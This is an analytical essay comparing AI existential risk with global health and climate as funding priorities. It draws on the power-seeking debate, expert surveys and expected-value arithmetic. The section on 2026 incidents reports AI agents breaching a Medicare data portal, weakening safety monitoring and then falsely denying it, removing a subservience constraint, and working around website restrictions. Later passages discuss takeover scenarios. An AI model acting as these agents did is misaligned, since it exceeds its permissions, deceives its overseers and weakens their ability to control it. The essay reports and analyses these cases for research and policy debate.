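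Dario Amodei has asked Congress more than once to regulate every frontier AI company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The promised rewrite will reveal more about the company's motives than his public appeals, particularly if it lets regulators set standards that Anthropic might fail.

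## How strong is the evidence that AI could escape human control?

As Grunewald concluded, the likelihood of extinction matters more than whether talk of it is a distraction. People who agreed on that likelihood would still argue about who should control AI, but they would disagree much less about priorities.

In September 2026, Anthropic employees warned that AI like theirs could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport soon replied, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. Anyone who starts from that premise will look for harm in the pursuit of superintelligence instead.

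### What AI agents did in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. In September OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it* (2026). They were the first under a new disclosure policy, and one involved an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, mostly from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

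In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

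Anthropic published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

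These cases show that two leading developers currently can't reliably keep their agents within limits and don't always notice when an agent crosses one. The slow detection is arguably worse than the behaviour, because the ability to switch an agent off is only reassuring if someone is watching it.

The cases don't show how common the behaviour is. The companies run huge numbers of tasks, so a few dozen failures might be a tiny fraction, but they can only publish the failures they found. The cases also don't show that an agent could take over. It would have to keep running after its developer tried to stop it, obtain its own computers and money, and hold out against governments, which is far more than breaking into a portal.

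*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) concludes from the Medicare breach that the real danger is mundane, and that the AI companies' fixation on a coming machine god makes it worse. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan also rejects the idea that the rogue agents vindicate the pessimists, in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Korman is right that the portal's owners needed better security whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. But "mundane" describes how much damage the agent did, not why it did it. An agent that pushes past a restriction to finish a job is a nuisance while people can stop it, and the dispute is about what the same tendency would lead to in a system they couldn't stop.

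### Why almost any goal might lead to power

Many alignment researchers expect the tendency to get worse because of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom described in 2012. He argued that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. 80,000 Hours relies on the same idea when it warns that almost any long-term goal would give a system reasons to gain power.

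The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this argument moves too quickly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) first distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help most people with most of their plans, but it doesn't follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Even an agent that does seek power may seek only a little. Extinction or something like it would require a wide range of AI systems to seek power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that nobody has established that they would, a claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

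The usual argument that AI could escape human control is that training could leave it without the scruples that stop people from robbing banks. Training does sometimes produce behaviour that researchers didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for how high it got the top of the red brick. It stood the red brick on end instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys as a goal in itself and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

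Thorstad replies that the real examples involve very simple systems and that modern language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is the weakest part of the paper. A model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that the agents recognised they were exceeding what their operators intended and carried on. A model's good answers to moral questions are therefore a poor guide to its conduct, though the case doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

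### The attempt to prove it

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on the best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power an agent has in a situation, or state, as roughly how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

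V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. E is the average over possible goals. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in any of three states there. Each of these four endings has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, "off" gets the highest one in a quarter of the shuffles, so the agent does better by staying on in the other three-quarters. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such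 agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that staying switched on is not the same as disempowering humanity. Power in this sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

He also argues that if the proof did describe real agents, the danger would be easy to remove by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine Dreamland states and three in the room, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the shuffles, so most agents would go there. A clever agent would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and not be drawn to them, but then counting states, as the original argument did, is a bad way to predict what a clever agent will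 do.

Thorstad's last objection is that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling. A person who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more bad options than good ones, but adding to the list of possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. That depends on how the person came to have their values, and the proof leaves out training, which shapes an AI's goals.

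These objections show that the theorem does not predict how AI will behave. Actual training could still produce dangerous goals, and whether it does is a question for experiments. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, not that AI is safe.

He does think this should affect how people rank causes. Many longtermists call AI the leading existential risk of the century, so doubt about its likelihood would make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. He also wants the case for AI risk to be strong enough to match the political interest in it. Price, by contrast, put the burden of proof on people who would ignore the danger. The two philosophers are partly answering different questions, since a weak argument can be enough to justify looking into a danger, but moving money away from fighting malaria requires some idea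 of how large that danger is.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander, who has argued that fear of AI doesn't require longtermism, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport, and put his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at length in November. Despite their tone, both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, as Robbins (2026) notes in a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

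Pinker first argues that pessimists misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below the human level. He cites studies finding that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together in people, rats and other primates, and says the same is true across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and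 forecast politics best.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's record on AI. In 2022, AI models struggled with questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to answer these correctly, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Since then, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

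Alexander clearly has the better argument about whether AI will keep improving, but he answers Pinker's point about experiments less well. Even a brilliant machine would have to test a new drug or weapon, which takes time and equipment and gives people a chance to notice. That would slow a takeover, though a system could be dangerous without knowing everything.

They also disagree about what goals an AI would have. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a desire. Pinker still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. In Robbins's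 summary of Alexander's view, a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended because it generalises wrongly or finds shortcuts to a reward. The 2026 incidents fit Alexander's account better than a lust for domination, since in most of Anthropic's cases Claude was getting round an obstacle. But Pinker could fairly reply that working around a website's restriction is far less extreme than the doom scenarios he rejects.

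Pinker is also reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, but Alexander expects people to hand over control. AI's dependence on people does protect them for now, but it would give a hostile AI a reason to cooperate only until factories and power stations could run without human workers. In one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligence that seems to be aligned cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills everyone once they are in its way.

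Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can put a number on the danger. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". He also points out that the authors of "AI 2027" considered 2027 the most likely year for their forecast, and that it was only six weeks away. (The most likely single year can still be fairly unlikely, and their median dates were later.)

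Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ too widely to be precise measurements. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 percent and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. But this spread is no more a reason to trust LeCun's estimate than Yampolskiy's, and anyone who decides how much to spend on the danger is relying on some estimate, even if they don't write it down.

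### Why experts disagree

Better evidence wouldn't help much if the dispute were mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether it is by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many prominent people in AI. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI's effects from 493 episodes released between 2018 and 2026, and to break the reasoning into premises. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises each pair disagreed on.

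The comparison on existential risk covered 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. About 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Another 19 percent were about present facts, and only 11 percent were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

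The result depends on premises the models inferred, since most of the conclusions rested on at least one that the guest never stated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. For the dispute over priorities, the larger problem is that the study compared podcast guests on whether AI will kill everyone. People who disagree about that are unlikely to disagree about whether it would be bad. They could still disagree about whether to spend the next dollar on preventing it or on treating malaria, which the study didn't examine.

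Field emailed a survey to 1,090 AI experts, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. The other group saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 2.9.

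Some of the answers are less polarised than the two clusters suggest. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and holding both is close to the position of a critic who thinks alignment deserves some money but gets too much.

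The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. In Field's table, 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (In his abstract, Field says only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match the table.) Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who find an idea far-fetched tend not to read about it, so the scepticism may have caused the ignorance. The sample was also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

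*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024 who had presented work at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to promote a product can't explain their answers. Hubinger's 10 percent is therefore not unusual in the field. But being experts in building AI doesn't make these researchers experts in predicting its effects on the world.

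### Forecasts of AI progress

Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have changed substantially, which is a reason for caution about their other estimates. Field cites an earlier survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. By late 2026, even some of the forecasters with relatively long timelines expected it much sooner.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that November that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this largely on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own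 development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Marcus rejects Coxon's suggestion that humanity might not be here in five years. He thinks Coxon is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of Coxon's claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

Patel's argument depends on whether success in mathematics will carry over to other work. A computer can check a proof within hours, so a model can try thousands of approaches and learn which ones succeed. Running a company or a laboratory gives slower and less clear feedback. If that difference matters a lot, Erdil's later date is more plausible.

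Neither forecast includes an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who accepts Patel's dates could still share Thorstad's doubts, and so expect superintelligence by 2030 without expecting it to seize power. A person could also accept Erdil's date of 2040 and think the danger is grave, though there would then be another decade to find out whether it is.

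## How the ranking changes with probability, money and future people

The ranking depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe, how much of that danger an extra dollar removes, what the dollar could do elsewhere, and whether people not yet born count. Two people can therefore disagree tenfold about the chance of catastrophe and still agree on where the next dollar should go.

### The formula

Effective altruists look for causes that are, in the shorthand Olvera quotes, "important, neglected, and tractable". 80,000 Hours, among others, treats these as numbers to multiply:

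good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good that would come from solving 1 percent of the problem, for instance in lives saved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve if resources grew by 1 percent. It is one percentage divided by another, so it has no unit.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one more dollar adds to current resources, which is 100 divided by current spending in dollars.

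Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, research on it receives $50 million, and 10 percent more money would prevent 1 percent of the deaths. Scale is then 1,000 lives for each percent of deaths prevented, tractability is 0.1 percent of deaths prevented for each percent of extra funding, and neglectedness is two millionths of a percent of extra funding per dollar. Multiplying the three gives 0.0002 lives per dollar, or $5,000 per life. If donors were already spending $100 million and tractability were the same, an extra dollar would do half as much good.

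Neglect doesn't make a cause promising by itself. Hardly anyone funds research on perpetual-motion machines, and the next dollar would still achieve nothing.

Donors to health charities can calculate the cost per life saved directly from trials. Donors to alignment work have to estimate it with the formula, and spending is the only part of the formula that anyone can look up.

### What each field spends

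The $336 million for alignment research that Müller and Spielkamp cite comes from a 2023 LessWrong post and is out of date. The passage, quoted on Longterm Wiki, shows that this was Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety since 2017, about 12 percent of its giving. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million, more than the entire sum Müller and Spielkamp cite, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

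The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, whose grants total about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are guesses, and money that passes from one funder to another may be counted twice. The totals also include policy work and training for newcomers, so alignment research alone gets less. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and puts the 2025 total at $0.22 billion. But the bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on aligning their own models, which could exceed all the grants combined. It also leaves out most public money, such as Britain's contribution to the Alignment Project, an international fund set up by AISI that now totals £27 million.

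Nobody seems to publish an annual total for AI ethics funding. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, one of the largest such commitments. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local non-profits, but they will mostly explore how AI can help their communities rather than study its harms.

Spending on global health and climate is better documented, though the figures for each measure very different things. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates how much donors give towards health in poorer countries, excluding what those countries spend themselves. This aid fell by more than a fifth in 2025, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). It had peaked at $80 billion during the pandemic, and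 EATG's *Funding for lifesaving global health programs forecasted to reach 15-year low* reports a forecast of $36 billion by 2030. The OECD also expects health aid from rich governments to fall again this year, according to its *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026).

Climate Policy Initiative (2026) counts all public and private climate investment, including $332 billion that households spent in 2024 on things like electric cars and heat pumps. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) counts only what foundations and individuals give to limit climate change.

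| Field | What the figure counts | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Grants from eleven funders | 2025 | about $0.55 billion |
| AI safety | Expected grants from the same funders | 2026 | about $1.8 billion |
| AI ethics | Humanity AI's pledge only | yearly average | $0.1 billion |
| Global health | Donors' aid to poorer countries | 2025 | $39.1 billion |
| Climate | Philanthropy | 2024 | $11.7 to $18.4 billion |
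| Climate | All public and private investment | 2025 | $2.1 trillion |

How neglected AI safety is relative to climate change depends on which climate spending is counted. AI safety is more than a thousand times as neglected if all climate investment counts, but only seven to ten times as neglected if philanthropy alone counts. Donors should probably use something closer to the philanthropy-only figure, because total investment includes purchases such as an electric car bought to save on petrol, which don't do the work of a climate charity.

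AI safety is also rapidly becoming less neglected. Its funding has grown from $0.55 billion to $1.8 billion in a year, which has cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds if tractability has stayed the same. Coefficient Giving has committed just over $150 million to biosecurity so far this year, far less than to AI. A donor who fully accepts the case for preventing extinction might therefore now do more good by funding work on pandemics, although governments already spend much more on pandemics.

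### Money from the AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, held a stake worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away only about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation's chair, Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". The work on AI resilience will start with the safety of AI models, biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. The funder bulletin's guess is that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026.

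Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds that the company matches its employees' donations unusually generously, and estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff together hold about $370 billion for charity. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, nearly as much as all donors now give for health in poorer countries. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

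Most of that money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public at high prices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for independent checks on AI.

Alignment research might not be able to use a sudden large increase in funding. In PierreChuzeville's model, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it and doesn't catch up until 2033. The model is a scenario, not a forecast, and its spending limit looks low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. But Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra researcher may be worth much more to the field than an extra donation,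 and alignment could be the best choice of career but a mediocre choice for donations.

### A worked comparison

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and $1 billion of alignment research would cut that chance by a hundredth, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected saving is

8,300,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 830,000 lives.

The same $1 billion spent on health aid would save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, a typical estimate for very good health charities. Alignment would do about four times as much good, even without assuming a tiny risk or counting anyone not yet born, so the weighting argument fails with these numbers.

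The two are equal when the chance of extinction, p, satisfies

8,300,000,000 × p × 0.01 = 200,000,

which gives a p of about 0.24 percent. Below that, health aid saves more lives.

Modest changes to the assumptions move this threshold. Counting years of life instead of lives raises it to 0.36 percent, because a small child saved by a net might live another 60 years, while people alive today have about 40 years left on average in Bostrom's model. Health charities also run out of their best opportunities as they grow. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says its grants could rise from $418 million in 2025 to $1 billion or more in 2026, and that it now funds programmes at six times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, down from eight. Coefficient Giving has halved its own bar, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* notes. If the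 last dollar of health aid does only six-eighths as much good as before, saving a life costs about $6,700 and the threshold falls to 0.18 percent. Most of GiveWell's grants are still well above its minimum.

Many published estimates of AI risk don't belong in this calculation because they cover more than extinction. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked survey respondents about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. An AI takeover that left people alive would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't kill 8.3 billion people.

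### How much of the danger money can remove

Debates about AI risk mostly concern the chance of disaster. The share of the risk that money can remove matters just as much, and there is far less evidence about it. The table shows how many lives $1 billion of alignment research would be expected to save, for comparison with the 200,000 from health aid.

| Chance of extinction | Research removes 1/100 of it | Research removes 1/1,000 | Research removes 1/10,000 |
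|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,300,000 | 830,000 | 83,000 |
| 1% | 830,000 | 83,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 83,000 | 8,300 | 830 |

Even at Hubinger's 10 percent, health aid saves more lives if $1 billion reduces the danger by only a ten-thousandth. Lifland thought such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. With a tenfold error, the true figure could be as low as 83,000 or as high as 8.3 million, rather than 830,000, which could easily reverse the ranking.

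Alignment research can also backfire, as it arguably did by helping to produce ChatGPT. Suppose $1 billion of it has a 60 percent chance of cutting the danger by a hundredth and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected saving falls from 830,000 lives to 166,000, which is fewer than health aid would save for the same money. So someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still reasonably decline to fund alignment research if they doubt that it helps.

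### Adding future people

Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that are best for the far future, and that people ought to choose them. They get from the claim about value to the claim about duty by arguing that, when the stakes are this high, it would be wrong not to act if acting requires little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule.

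They also assume that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 percent of AI catastrophes, but they set the risk of catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. Under these assumptions, every $100 spent on prevention does as much good as saving 100 lives, even in their smallest scenario of a hundred trillion future people. The same $100 would save a fiftieth of a life if spent on health aid that saves one life per $5,000.

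The next table again uses a 1 percent chance of extinction that $1 billion cuts by a hundredth. The middle row uses Thorstad's example, in which every century has ten billion people and a 20 percent risk of extinction.

| Who counts | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Chance of extinction at which health aid is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 830,000 | 0.24% |
| Future people too, with high risk in every century | 5 million | 0.04% |
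| A hundred trillion future people | 10 billion | 0.00002% |

If a hundred trillion people are at stake, alignment comes out ahead of health aid even when the chance of extinction is only one in five million. It also comes out ahead if each future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, because it would still save the equivalent of 10 million lives, 50 times what health aid saves. Longtermists can therefore be wrong about many details and still rank alignment first. A funder that practised worldview diversification would still not let this calculation decide its whole budget.

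The comparison is lopsided, though, because it includes the distant effects of alignment research but only the immediate effects of health aid. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and a healthier country may handle dangerous technology better or worse. Nobody knows how large these effects are, or whether they are good on balance.

### Thorstad's objections to the calculation

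Thorstad questions whether AI would seek power, and therefore how likely disaster is. He separately argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) that common longtermist calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing the risk.

In 2013, for example, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. He assumed that humanity could last a billion years and that 10¹⁶ people could live in that time. Such a cut is harder to achieve than it sounds. A billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance (a millionth of a percentage point) of surviving them all, the average risk per century has to stay below about two in a million, which no research programme today could guarantee.

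If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the programme in the table saves 5 million lives, not 10 billion, because it makes only this century safer.

Thorstad also questions the assumption that a long future must contain many people. Birth rates have fallen in most countries. If each century had half as many people as the one before, the total from now on would be only twice this century's population, however long humanity lasted. The programme would then save 2 million lives.

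Longtermists can reply that if there is even a 1 percent chance that the risk soon falls and a hundred trillion people live afterwards, that chance adds 100 million expected lives, 500 times what health aid saves. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the value then comes from a future that the person making the calculation thinks has only a 1 percent chance of happening.

### Invented probabilities

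In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known detailed estimate of AI risk. He broke the argument for that risk into six premises, which Thorstad lists.

1. It will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
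4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true. Their product is about 5 percent. Halving three of them would give 0.6 percent, and halving five would give 0.16 percent, which is low enough for health aid to save more living people in the worked comparison.

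Müller and Spielkamp call this kind of result false precision. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from people's opinions, rather than from repeated observations like those used to estimate how often a coin lands heads. They argue that putting these opinions into a formula hides how little anyone knows, and that powerful decision-makers like the apparent clarity. They also suspect a bias towards dangers with short, simple chains of causes. For instance, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a global threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but much harder to model, so longtermists pay it less attention.

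Müller and Spielkamp are right that Carlsmith's 5 percent isn't a measurement, but donors can't avoid guessing. Without knowing the true risk, a donor can calculate the probability at which the ranking changes, which is 0.24 percent on given assumptions, and then ask whether they would bet on the risk being higher. The bias towards simple causes is a good reason to include complicated ones in the ranking, and Müller and Spielkamp accept that someone would have to study how common this bias is.

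Critics say that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method. This is fair if the method counts a hundred trillion future people, but if it counts only people alive today, it puts health aid first whenever the risk from AI is low enough.

Errors in estimates also bias a ranking of causes. Suppose several causes are equally good, and researchers estimate the value of each with large errors. The cause at the top of their list will be one they overrated. Speculative estimates have the largest errors, so a sensible donor would reduce them before comparing them with well-tested ones. Dividing alignment's 830,000 lives by ten would put alignment behind health aid. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number, but using the unadjusted estimate would also be a choice.

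### Tiny chances of vast value

If there will be 10³² future lives, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, a grant with a two-in-10²⁷ chance of preventing extinction would do as much good as saving 200,000 children for certain. Many people think a calculation with that result contains a mistake.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of trades. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, but are offered a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten million instead. Most people would accept. The next offer is a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred million, and so on. After 20,000 such trades, you would have a two-in-a-billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and would probably save nobody. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, although each seems worth accepting, or deny that a series of improvements makes the final option better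 than the first. A donor can reasonably refuse at some point, but will struggle to explain why they refused that trade rather than another.

Ignoring every tiny chance doesn't work well either, because the size of the chance depends on what the donor counts as one decision. In the worked comparison, the whole $1 billion programme has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction, while a $5,000 donation has a one-in-two-billion chance. If a chance that small were a reason not to donate, similar reasoning would keep most people from voting. Judging the programme as a whole makes more sense, and safety regulators take a one-in-10,000 chance seriously.

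### Rights that don't add up

Müller and Spielkamp also object that some wrongs shouldn't be added up and weighed against benefits. On a rights-based view, benefits elsewhere can't make up for violating someone's basic rights, and human dignity doesn't increase with the size of the population. The Dutch tax authority could not have justified ruining innocent families by giving the money to alignment research.

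This objection is strong when applied to a government or company that causes present harms, since its duty to stop doesn't depend on what else it could do with the money. It is much weaker when applied to a donor choosing between two charities, who violates nobody's rights by picking either. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty also doesn't cover actions that break serious moral rules.

Another approach is to compare how much each individual would gain, instead of adding up benefits to different people. The philosopher Emma Curran argues that longtermism does badly by this standard. In the worked comparison, alignment research lowers each living person's chance of dying by one in 10,000. If a mosquito net costs $5 and nets save a life for every $5,000, each net has about a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a death. A family that receives a net therefore gains about ten times as much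 as anyone gains from the research, so by this standard the nets should come first, even though the research saves more lives in total.

That gives a clear reason to prefer health aid without disputing any of the probabilities. But the same reasoning would require a health ministry to spend its money on one patient with a deadly disease before vaccinating a million people who each face a small risk, even if the vaccines would save hundreds of lives, and few people would accept that.

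### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case avoids most of these objections because it leaves out future generations. American agencies generally approve a rule if it costs less than about $10 million for each life it is likely to save. By that standard, a $1 billion programme passes if it saves 100 Americans on average. The programme in the worked comparison would save an average of 34,000 of the country's 340 million people. It would still pass if the chance of extinction were only 0.003 percent, about an eightieth of the chance at which the programme and health aid do equally well.

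Shulman and Thornley argue that governments that followed this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as strong longtermists would.

The test ignores lives saved abroad, so it can't rank alignment against mosquito nets. But a government could fund alignment without cutting malaria programmes, by taking the money from domestic safety measures that cost far more per life saved. Many measures against present harms would also pass the test. Correcting a biased hospital algorithm, for example, would pass if it cost $1 million and prevented one death, because agencies already pay ten times as much per death prevented.

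## Would aligned AI solve the social problems?

The comparison between alignment research and health aid included the deaths an AI catastrophe would cause, but not the lives an aligned AI might save. Some effective altruists think those benefits are a strong reason to put alignment first. They argue that if a superintelligence could end malaria in a few years, money spent on aligning it would also help to fight malaria.

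### The argument for waiting

Written out in full, the deferral argument has five premises.

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within a decade or two.
2. If it is aligned, it will be able to solve problems such as disease, poverty and climate change far faster than people can.
3. The people who control it will use it for that.
4. Leaving those problems until then costs little.
5. If it isn't aligned, it will undo whatever people have achieved in the meantime.

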